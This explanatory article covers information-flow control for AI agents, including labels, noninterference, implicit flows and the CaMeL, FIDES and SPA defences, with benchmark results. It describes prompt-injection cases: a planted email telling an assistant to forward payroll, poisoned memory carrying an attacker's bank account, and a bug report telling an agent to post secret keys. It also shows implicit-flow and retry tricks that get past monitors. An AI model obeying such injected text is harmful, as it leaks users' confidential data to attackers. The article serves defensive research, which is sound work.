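# Information-flow limits for AI agents and proofs that hold while the agents change

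## What data does an agent handle, and what can change while it runs?

An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program, called the harness, that lets it read data, call tools and act on the results. The harness turns the model's text into actions such as opening a file or sending an email. Information-flow limits govern what data an agent may read, what it may combine and where it may send the result. Computer scientists have worked on such limits since the 1970s, at first mostly for military systems, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that no run of a fixed program will ever break them. But an agent's model, memory, tools and rules all change while it is in use, so a proof about last month's system may not cover today's.

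### The agent loop

The harness keeps a conversation history, a list of messages that each carry a role. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual form. The history starts with a system message containing the developer's general instructions, followed by a user message with the task. The harness turns the history into one string, adds descriptions of the available tools and passes it all to the model. The model returns either a plain-language answer or a tool request in a fixed format that the harness can recognise. The harness runs any requested tool, appends the result to the history as a tool message and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

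The model only produces text. The harness opens files and sends data when the model requests it, so a check in the harness can block an action regardless of what the model wrote. One weakness of this loop is that whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model reads next.

Suppose an office assistant can read the company's payroll file, read email from outside and send email. Its user, a payroll manager, asks it to summarise this month's payroll and any open questions in the inbox, then email the summary to the finance director. A stranger has sent an email to that inbox that includes an instruction for AI assistants to forward the payroll file to an address outside the company.

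### Why the model makes a poor guard

If the model acts on that line, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which text in the data an agent reads works as an instruction. This is possible because an email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's own request all reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent has no structural mechanism for separating these sources. Training can make a model favour the user's words over a stranger's, but cannot guarantee that it will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into using. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection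 risks*, the centre thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem as programmers can fix SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes three related methods aimed at stealing data through a widely used office assistant.

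How often an injection works depends heavily on the model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 long computer tasks and planted hostile instructions in the files, settings and terminal output that the agents met along the way. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. In one comparison, warnings in the prompt cut mean success from 58.2% to 14.3%. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later ones may do better. Even the lowest rate is too high to rely on the model as a guard, because an attacker can send many emails. At 3.2% a try, a hundred independent tries would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

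Measured rates can also be too high. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports a rate of 0% for one model after correcting four faults in testing, where earlier results had given 62.8%. The model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. This is encouraging but does not guarantee that the model will always resist, because a model that followed planted text 3% of the time would produce the same result in more than a quarter of such tests.

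Computer security faced a similar problem long before language models. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, describes a text editor that works well but, without the user's knowledge, copies a confidential file to where an outsider can read it. Ensuring that every program is free of such tricks is impractical, so the remedy was to trust the people and impose controls that no program could bypass. A language model with a stranger's email in its context is in much the same position as that editor. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* likewise concludes that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can cause any action that an agent can take at its user's request.

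### Labels and the join

Information-flow controls rely on labels that travel with the data. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, and an integrity label marks its source as trusted or untrusted. In Sandhu's example, confidentiality keeps an employee from learning the boss's salary, and integrity keeps the employee from changing his or her own.

Labels have an order, and data may flow up it but not down. Public is below secret, so public data may flow into a secret place, but secret data may not flow into a public one. Trusted is below untrusted, which may seem backwards, because trusted data may go anywhere while untrusted data must stay out of places that require trusted data. Pairing the two kinds of label gives four combinations.

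| Label | In the office assistant | May flow to places with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The user's request | Any of the four |
| Public, untrusted | The stranger's email | Public, untrusted; secret, untrusted |
| Secret, trusted | The payroll file | Secret, trusted; secret, untrusted |
| Secret, untrusted | A summary of both | Secret, untrusted only |

When an agent combines data, the result takes the join of the labels: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. With ⊔ as the sign for the join, secret ⊔ public = secret and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For pairs, the join works on each part separately:

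(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted).

The summary thus ends up with a label that neither of its sources had.

This arrangement is called a lattice. Denning proposed it in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), arguing that the meaning of information flow more or less requires it. It would be absurd, for example, to let a program store a + b in a place where it may not store a, because it could store a there by setting b = 0. Bell and LaPadula had already built a mathematical model of secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In the model's usual modern form, a program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Biba gave the corresponding rules for integrity, which forbid low-integrity data from flowing into high-integrity objects.

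When the loop starts on the payroll manager's summary, the history holds only the developer's and the user's messages, which are public and trusted. The history becomes secret and trusted after the assistant reads the payroll file, then secret and untrusted after it reads the stranger's email. The summary that the model writes next gets the same label, even if it contains no words from the email, because nobody can trace precisely which parts of a model's input shaped its output. Costa and colleagues accept that this is sometimes stricter than necessary.

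Suppose the model then requests two emails, one sending the summary to the finance director and the other sending the payroll file to the stranger's address. A rule that secret data may go only to people with permission to read it allows the first email and blocks the second. An injection could still have distorted the figures in the summary, but it could not send them outside. A second rule, that untrusted data may not influence consequential actions such as sending mail, blocks both emails, including the one the user asked for. If the assistant had mailed the payroll figures to the finance director before opening the inbox, both rules would have allowed it.

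Real systems often replace "secret" with a list of permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers common to all the sources. In an example from Microsoft, an assistant working for Alex reads one email that Alex and Priya may see, with a preview of the quarterly sales, and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, so the assistant may not send it to Marco without asking. Marco was only curious, but the label stops an honest mistake the same way it would stop an attack.

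### From rules to proofs

A sink is a point where data leaves the agent or causes an effect, such as the assistant's email tool. The policy is the set of rules for which labelled data may reach which sink. The monitor is the fixed software that checks every action against the policy and allows or refuses it. In the design by Costa and colleagues, this check happens immediately before each tool call, and the tool runs only if the check passes.

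Proving anything about such a system requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For the assistant, it might be that no email with a secret label ever goes to an address outside the company. This specification omits nearly everything users want from an assistant, including good summaries. A proof of functional correctness would cover the program's whole intended behaviour. The specification is also weaker than noninterference, which requires that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see.

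The statement about emails is an invariant if it is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step. It is true at the start because the assistant has sent nothing. Reading a file or an email sends nothing, so the statement remains true. Only sending mail could make it false, and the monitor refuses to send any secret email to an outside address. The statement therefore holds after any number of steps. A proof is this kind of argument with all the reasoning made explicit, and a computer can check each line of the larger ones. Denning used the same pattern to argue that if every single operation is secure, so is any sequence of them, provided that whenever information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C.

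The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to apply to the running system. The harness must send every email through the monitor, and the labels must be right. If a clerk marks the payroll file as public, the agent can email the salaries to outsiders without violating the invariant. Designers also differ on what they include in the trusted base. Costa and colleagues trust the tool descriptions, whereas Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, assume the attacker can write them and even control some of the tools. A proof that relies on fewer assumptions gives a stronger guarantee but is usually harder to get.

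*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda from the research organisation RAND and the security lab Irregular. Its experts ranked formal verification of security properties, meaning proofs of this general kind, ninth in importance.

### Four kinds of adaptation

The most obvious change is replacing or retraining the model. A company may switch its assistant to a new model overnight, and given the spread in resistance that Nguyen and colleagues found, the old model's results are a poor guide to the new model's resistance. The monitor is separate software and can stay the same. Costa and colleagues, for example, ran the same policy checks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

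An agent's working state changes far more often, since every message alters the prompt and many agents also keep memories and plans between requests. Girrens and Wang give an example. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The instruction may now redirect the agent, but even if the model ignores it and plans the payment correctly, the money can go to the attacker's account. All of this can happen without any retraining. The office assistant runs the same risk if it stores its summary without the label, because the next day secret and untrusted text would look like ordinary notes. Attacks through memory are already practical. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts poisoned memory among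 four ways research teams broke agents within ten days in July 2026.

New code and tools change what an agent can do. If an assistant is given a calendar tool that can invite outside guests, payroll figures can leak in the text of an invitation, a sink that the old policy did not cover. Someone has to extend the protection to each new tool. In Microsoft's prototype gateway, which connects agents to outside tool servers, a developer adding a server must, for each tool, specify the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy. Even an unused tool can do harm, because its name and description usually enter the model's context, and a malicious description can steer the model.

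The policy itself may also change. The company might let an outside auditor receive payroll data, so that an email the monitor had to refuse on Monday is allowed on Tuesday. Classical theory mostly treated the policy as fixed. In Denning's definition, as Sandhu restates it, the set of files can change, but the set of labels, the permitted flows and the join cannot. Another common assumption, called tranquility, is that only a security officer can change the label on a particular file or program. Gekker and colleagues expect agents' permissions to keep changing as deployment spreads and regulation develops. They ask for numbered versions of each policy, so that an auditor can still judge an old action by the rules in force when the agent took it.

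## What does an information-flow guarantee promise?

The office assistant's invariant, that no email with a secret label goes to an address outside the company, protects secrets only if they are labeled correctly. A stronger guarantee would be that nobody outside the company could work out anything about the salaries from what the assistant does. Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition of this idea in 1982 and called it noninterference.

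### Comparing two runs

If the assistant satisfies noninterference, two runs that differ only in the salaries in the payroll file send exactly the same emails out of the company. The payroll manager's request, the emails in the inbox and the model's random choices are the same in both runs, and the guarantee holds for every such pair of payroll files. An outsider who sees only the outgoing emails therefore learns nothing about the salaries from them, because any other salaries would have produced the same emails.

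In symbols, let A(s, p) be the run of the system with secret inputs s and public inputs p, and let out(…) be the part of a run that the outsider can observe. Noninterference requires that

for all s, s′ and p: out(A(s, p)) = out(A(s′, p)).

Goguen and Meseguer's own version was slightly different. It applied to deterministic machines that take commands from several users, and required that deleting every command from users with high clearance would not change the outputs that users with low clearance see (Basin, *Formal Methods for Security*, 2021).

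Neither version mentions copying, so an assistant that hid the top salary in the number of exclamation marks in an email would fail the test, as would one that attached the payroll file. An assistant that never sent any email would pass, because noninterference does not require a system to be useful. The guarantee covers only what the definition of out includes. If out does not include time, a system can satisfy the formula and still leak through its timing. Basin gives the example of an encryption function that takes longer on some secrets than on others. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model.

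Noninterference, taken literally, is also too strict for most real software. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a guessed password was right, so practical systems add deliberate exceptions, called declassification.

The same definition works for integrity, with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones. Let u be the untrusted inputs, t the trusted inputs and trusted(…) the part of the result with a trusted label. The requirement is that

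for all u, u′ and t: trusted(A(u, t)) = trusted(A(u′, t)).

For the office assistant, this means that replacing the stranger's email with any other text would not change who receives the summary or whether the assistant sends it. The wording of the summary may change, provided that the summary is labelled untrusted. "Any other text" includes every possible prompt injection, which no set of test attacks can cover. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies this form of the definition to a small programming language for writing agents. The guarantee does not make the trusted part of the result correct, as the model can still pick the wrong recipient without an attacker's help.

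### Why one run is not enough

A simpler rule than noninterference is that the assistant may send no mail after it has read the payroll file. An auditor could check this from the log of a single run by looking for a step that reads the file and a later step that sends mail. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses nearly the same example, a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, and calls such a rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. The rule divides all possible traces into good and bad ones, and a system obeys it if all its traces are good.

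Noninterference can't be judged from a single trace. Suppose the log shows that the assistant read the payroll file and then asked a supplier to move a meeting to Tuesday. The email leaks nothing if the assistant would have sent it whatever the salaries were, but it leaks information about payroll if the assistant proposes Tuesday when payroll is over budget and Thursday otherwise. The log is identical in both cases, so the auditor has to know what the assistant would have done with a different payroll file. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of this kind a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it classifies whole systems, each represented by all its possible runs. Every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty that no trace property could express.

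The step-by-step reasoning used to prove invariants also works for many hyperproperties. To check a deterministic program for noninterference, one can take two copies of it, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and treat the pair as one larger program. Noninterference then becomes an ordinary invariant of the pair, namely that the public variables of the two copies agree at the start and still agree at the end. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method, with k copies, works for any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most k partial runs.

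A monitor can observe only the current run, so it has to enforce a stricter rule about single runs that implies the property about pairs. The ban on email after reading payroll is one such rule. If the payroll file is the only secret, every email is sent before the assistant has seen any salaries, so it cannot depend on them. But the ban also blocks the summary for the finance director and any harmless email about a meeting.

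An update that only removes possible behaviours cannot break a trace property, because every remaining trace already satisfied it, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and nothing determines which. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs are independent of the secret. If an update removes the first two options, the system always outputs h and violates the policy, even though the old system could do everything the new one does. Some versions of noninterference avoid this problem. For example, observational determinism requires a system to look deterministic to anyone without access to secrets, and removing behaviours cannot break it.

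### Leaks through a branch

Programs leak secrets in two ways. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, illustrates both with a secret variable h and a public variable l. The statement l = h + 1 is an explicit flow because it computes l from the secret. The statement "if h then l = 1 else l = 0" is an implicit flow. It assigns only constants to l, but the value of l reveals which branch the program took, and therefore something about h.

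An agent branches each time it chooses its next tool. Garby and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a customer's bank account and receives an injected instruction to email the word "rich!" to an attacker if the balance is above some threshold. The word itself is not secret, but the attacker learns from its arrival that the balance is above the threshold. Each test reveals one bit, so twenty tests with well-chosen thresholds would be enough to identify one balance among a million possible balances.

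One defence is to give everything that happens inside a branch at least the label of the condition. If the condition is secret, any email sent or variable changed inside the branch also counts as secret. This stops the "rich!" email but not the following program, in which x is secret and y and z start out public. In *Typed Faceted Values for Secure Information Flow in Haskell*, Austin, Knowles and Flanagan trace the program back to Fenton's *Memoryless Subsystems* (1974).

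```
y = true
z = true
if x then y = false
if y then z = false
send z
```

| Step | When x is true | When x is false |
|---|---|---|
| y = true, z = true | Both true and public | Both true and public |
| if x then y = false | y becomes false and secret | Skipped: y stays true and public |
| if y then z = false | Skipped: z stays true and public | z becomes false and stays public |
| send z | Sends true | Sends false |

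In both runs, z ends up equal to x and still has a public label, so the monitor lets the program send it. This happens because run-time labelling changes a label only when the program carries out an assignment. When x is false, y keeps its old value because of x, but no assignment runs, so y's label doesn't change. When x is true, the same thing happens to z one line later. This type of leak has been known for half a century, and Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, a leading defence for AI agents.

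One remedy is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which Austin and Flanagan compare with two alternatives in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*. Under this rule, the monitor halts a run as soon as code inside a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a public variable. When x is true, the run halts at y = false and sends nothing. When x is false, the run skips that assignment, finishes and sends false.

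The same rule applies to an agent's conversation with its model. Garby and colleagues tell a model to remember that x is false, then tell it to set x to true only if a secret is true, then ask it for x. The conversation history has the same role as y in Fenton's program. Their interpreter stops the run at the second message, because a branch that depends on a secret may not add to a public conversation.

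The rule also halts harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan give one that sets y to true, changes it to false if x is true, then sets it back to true and returns it. The result is always true, so it reveals nothing about x, but the rule halts the program whenever x is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the rule halts a program even if it never uses the variable again. Austin and Flanagan propose letting the program change y but giving y a third label, "partially leaked", and halting only if the program later branches on y or uses it in another sensitive operation. Their harmless program then finishes, and Fenton's still halts, but one line later. Fenton instead ignored the forbidden assignment and let the program continue. His program then sends false whatever x is, which is secure but wrong when x is true.

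### What the weaker guarantees let through

Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, the recipient of z gets the value false when x is false and nothing when x is true. Anyone who waits long enough can tell the two apart, so the rule does not provide full noninterference. It provides termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that finish:

if A(s, p) and A(s′, p) both finish, then out(A(s, p)) = out(A(s′, p)).

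According to Austin and Flanagan, whether a run finishes may leak one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output as it runs. This leak is usually tolerable for a program that runs once, but agent harnesses often retry after a failure. Garby and colleagues show that an attacker can extract an entire secret, one bit per attempt, if the monitor does not control the retry loop.

Language models raise a second difficulty, because the same input can produce different outputs. Comparing only the possible outputs can miss a leak. The system that outputs 0, 1 or h can produce either 0 or 1 whatever the secret bit h is, but if it picks each option a third of the time, its output matches h two times in three. Probabilistic noninterference therefore requires that changing the secrets does not change the probability of any output. Its strict form requires the same for the probability of never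 finishing.

Combining the two ideas took some care. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring equal probabilities among the runs that finish, and found that this was the wrong definition. A monitor that halts one kind of run more often than another also changes the mix among the rest, so such a definition does not isolate the leak through termination. The definition they settled on treats unfinished runs as missing probability. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each observable output under two different secrets. The two are compatible if there is some ω such that

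μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every output, and the total of ω is at most 1.

Suppose that with one payroll file the assistant answers yes 50% of the time and no 30% of the time, and fails to finish in the other 20%. With another file, the figures are 40%, 50% and 10%. The larger figure for each answer is 50%, and together they add up to 100%, so the two sets of figures are compatible, because the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference. If the assistant always finished, and answered yes 60% of the time with one file and 40% with the other, the larger figures for yes and no would both be 60%. They would add up to 120%, so the assistant would fail the test.

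The definition also limits the size of the leak. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of output probabilities cannot exceed the average probability of not finishing. In the first example, both equal 0.15. For an agent that always finishes, the bound is zero and the definition reduces to strict probabilistic noninterference. An agent that often fails to finish gets a much weaker guarantee from the same theorem.

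Costa and colleagues establish explicit secrecy for their agent loop, a property that lets through far more because it ignores implicit flows. It considers only the steps that a run carried out, leaving out the conditions that led to them. The run is acceptable if replaying those steps with different secrets always has the same public effect. Fenton's program passes this test. When x is true, the steps are to set y and z to true, set y to false and send z, so replaying them sends true whatever x is. When x is false, the steps always send false. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy even though it reveals x to the recipient.

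Schoepe and colleagues show that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other. For example, a program that sends the secret h if h is zero and sends 0 otherwise satisfies noninterference, because it always sends 0. But when h is zero, it runs "send h", which would send a different value if h were different, so the program fails explicit secrecy.

| Guarantee | What an observer may still learn |
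|---|---|
| Noninterference, including its strict probabilistic form | Nothing from the outputs that the definition covers |
| Termination-insensitive noninterference | Whether the run finished |
| Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference | A limited amount, depending on how often runs fail to finish |
| Explicit secrecy | Anything that the choice of branches or tools reveals |

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for practical reasons. They argue that under full noninterference, an agent that has called a tool that may read secrets could essentially never call one that may write public data, so it could not send mail after reading payroll. Tools that track private data on phones and in web browsers have made the same compromise. However, Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky when the attacker controls the code and can choose which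 flows to exploit. The situation is similar when an agent obeys an injected instruction. The risk is smaller if the policy also stops untrusted text from influencing consequential tool calls, because the attacker can then no longer choose the branches that lead to those calls.

### When a collection is more sensitive than its parts

All of these guarantees take the labels on the inputs as given and rely on the join to label mixtures. Sometimes the join is not restrictive enough. Suppose one company file lists salaries by staff number and another lists names by staff number, and the company labels both as fit for internal use. Together they reveal everyone's salary. But joining a label with itself gives the same label, so the combined table is also marked fit for internal use.

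In an extreme case from Clarkson and Schneider's work, a system stores a secret by splitting it into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Sending out any one share is harmless, but the system must never send out all k, even across different runs. No label on an individual share can express this policy, because whether the system may send the last share depends on what it has already sent.

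*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) addresses a similar problem in finance. A consultant may advise many companies but should not see confidential data from two that compete. The policy groups files by company, and companies by conflict of interest. At first the consultant may open any file. After opening one from Bank A, the consultant may still read files from Bank A and from an oil company, but not from Bank B. Another consultant who started with Bank B could not open Bank A's files. The two banks' files can be equally sensitive and their labels never change, but each consultant's access depends on the record of what that person has already read.

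A rule about reading is not enough. One consultant could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's folder, where a colleague working for Bank B could find them. Brewer and Nash therefore also restricted writing, so someone who can read one company's raw data may not write to another company's files. Agents that share notes or memory need the same protection.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The stranger's attack on the payroll file depends on all three. Besides email, any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click can carry data out. In one attack that Willison cites, a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three, because it could read public messages from strangers, read private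 code and publish changes.

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. Anyone can check that when setting up an agent, without recording what it reads. But following this advice would rule out the office assistant, which needs the payroll file, the inbox and the ability to send mail. A less drastic rule applies the limit during each run: once the assistant has read both private data and untrusted content, it may no longer communicate with the outside. The monitor then has to track whether the assistant has read each kind. In the ordinary agent loop, the label on the conversation history already records this, since a history marked secret and untrusted means that two parts of the trifecta are in place. The Chinese Wall needs a more detailed record, because the label "secret" does not identify which bank the data came from.

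A monitor that judges each action in isolation cannot enforce either rule. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a required recovery time. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend their loop to check the labelled history and the sequence of past actions as well as the latest action.

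The monitor's record must also last as long as the information does. Suppose the assistant saves notes on Bank A on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday. If the monitor resets its record overnight, it will let the assistant open Bank B's files with the notes on Bank A still in memory. For the k shares, the monitor must keep its record even if the agent's memory is wiped, because the people who received the earlier shares still have them.

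## How do agent systems enforce flow limits, and how much useful work is lost?

In the plain agent loop, the stranger's email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and a strict monitor then blocks the summary the payroll manager asked for. Several newer designs avoid this by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Most follow a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and never reads untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.

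### Writing the program before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that every available model writes well, as Willison notes. For the payroll manager's request, it might look like this:

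```
payroll = read_file("payroll")
inbox = get_recent_emails()
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Summarise the payroll and any open questions",
    [payroll, inbox])
send_email(to=finance_director, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records, for every value, where the data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against that tool's policy. Only people who may read the payroll file may receive the summary. The finance director may read it, so the interpreter sends the email. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. That model might write a bad summary, but it cannot add a line to the program, and no existing line sends anything outside the company.

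Even when the program is fixed in advance, an attacker can control the values it uses. In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program has the quarantined model extract the address, then passes it to the email tool. If an attacker wrote the latest email, the program can run as intended and still send the reminder to the attacker. To prevent this, the email tool's policy has to require an address from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

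CaMeL also struggles when the right action depends on what the agent reads, because the privileged model cannot revise its program after seeing the results. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on a task that required reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out instructions for any of the tools, which in effect let the file's author choose the actions. With policy checks switched off, an injection succeeded in two of these trials, even though the privileged model had never seen the hostile text.

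### Hiding values from the planner

Costa and colleagues took a more flexible approach in FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, so the planner, the model that chooses the actions, can use the results so far to choose each step. The planner's context has a label, and when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. This keeps the context's label unchanged.

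| Step in the office assistant | What the planner sees | Label of the hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll file | The name of variable 1 | Secret, trusted |
| Read the stranger's email | The name of variable 2 | Public, untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model summarise both | The name of variable 3 | Secret, untrusted |
| Email variable 3 to the finance director | A confirmation | None |

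The planner's context stays public and trusted, so the stranger cannot have influenced the decision to send an email or the choice of recipient. A FIDES policy can require the tool call and the recipient to be trusted while allowing the message to draw on untrusted text. The monitor therefore allows the summary that the strict rule blocked in the plain loop. A policy that also required a trusted message would stop the stranger from spoiling the summary, but it would block the email again.

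Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner in FIDES may open a variable and read it, but its context then takes on the variable's label. If the assistant opened the stranger's email, it could no longer take consequential actions. When the planner needs only one fact, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting, it can have the quarantined model answer just yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can let a yes or no influence an action that free text may not. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because few of the test tasks needed it.

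Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts public bug reports. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secret keys and post the contents as a comment. The model may follow them and read the file, but FIDES blocks the comment because the file's contents are labeled private and the comment tool accepts only public data. Developers can instead send each blocked action to a person for approval.

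### Memory that keeps its labels

A stored result is safe to keep only as long as its label stays with it. Girrens and Wang built SPA for agents that reuse results from earlier requests. SPA stores each value with its label and a description for the planner. The description covers what the value represents, its format and which request produced it. It comes from the planner and the user's request, not from tool output, so hostile text in a result cannot get into it.

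Suppose the payroll manager asks the assistant on Tuesday to resend Monday's summary to the finance director. The planner recognises the summary from its description and adds a step to the plan to retrieve it. The retrieved summary is labelled secret and untrusted, as it would be if the assistant had just read the inbox, and the planner never sees its text.

Like CaMeL, SPA has its planner write a whole plan in advance, but it also checks every flow in the plan before running any of it. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. To catch implicit flows, the checker extends each condition's label to both of its branches. Variables cannot change their value, and those created inside a branch disappear when it ends, so the language cannot express Fenton's leaking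 program. If a plan fails the check, SPA abandons the request without asking for another plan, because feedback to the planner could become a new route for hostile content.

In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the agent stores a bank account number on Monday and needs it for a payment on Tuesday. The number is still untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted input, so SPA rejects the plan. This keeps the money from the attacker, but SPA would reject payment of a genuine invoice for the same reason.

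### Label creep

The rejected invoice is an example of label creep. The join can make a label more restrictive but never less, so reading more can only narrow what an agent may do next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Microsoft lists label creep as a limitation of its release. In that system, once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the report.

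Much of this restriction is unnecessary, because agents read many things that have no effect on what they do. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 400 scenarios, in half of which marked data influenced a later action. FIDES raised 106 false alarms in the 200 harmless scenarios, 94 of them in a group of 140 where the agent read the data but did not pass it on. FIDES also missed 92 of the 200 real flows, including 25 of the 30 that crossed from one session or agent to another, which supports the case for labelled memory. Another 23 misses were implicit flows, which explicit secrecy does not cover. The same paper introduces a rival tracker that raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows on these scenarios, so the comparison may be biased in that tracker's favour.

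Better system design can reduce label creep but probably can't eliminate it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to vary the number of agents, their connections and the tools each one had. Some features of the layout predicted the loss of useful work, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96. How the tools were divided among the agents also mattered a lot. No layout fully prevented the loss, so the study concludes that systems also need ways to lower labels deliberately. Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way, but its estimates missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes.

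### What enforcement costs

The most common test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. It also includes attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with the plain loop, both running on GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs.

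| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain loop, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the plain loop's average score across the four settings, weighted equally, from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks scores 50%, so hiding values recovers less than half of the lost work. Part of the remaining loss comes from the model rather than the policy, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the plain loop with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, and FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

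The travel tasks are an exception because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks don't reduce the work the plain loop completes there. Banking and Slack lose the most useful work. In more than 40% of their tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% in the workspace and 10% in travel. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks these as intended.

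Without the policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the plain loop and 21 against FIDES. With them, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted 20 successes against the plain loop and 3 against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and rejected them all. In some cases, the benchmark had counted an action that the monitor blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no links and leaked nothing confidential. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although attackers could still get the agent to take actions the policy allowed.

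CaMeL loses a similar share of its work in tests by other researchers. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL running on GPT-4o-mini completed 30.0% of AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, less than half the rate of an undefended agent. No attack against it succeeded. The paper promotes a competing defence and used a small, old model, so the figure may be a poor guide to CaMeL's performance with a current one. In reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on MiMo-v2.5 with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

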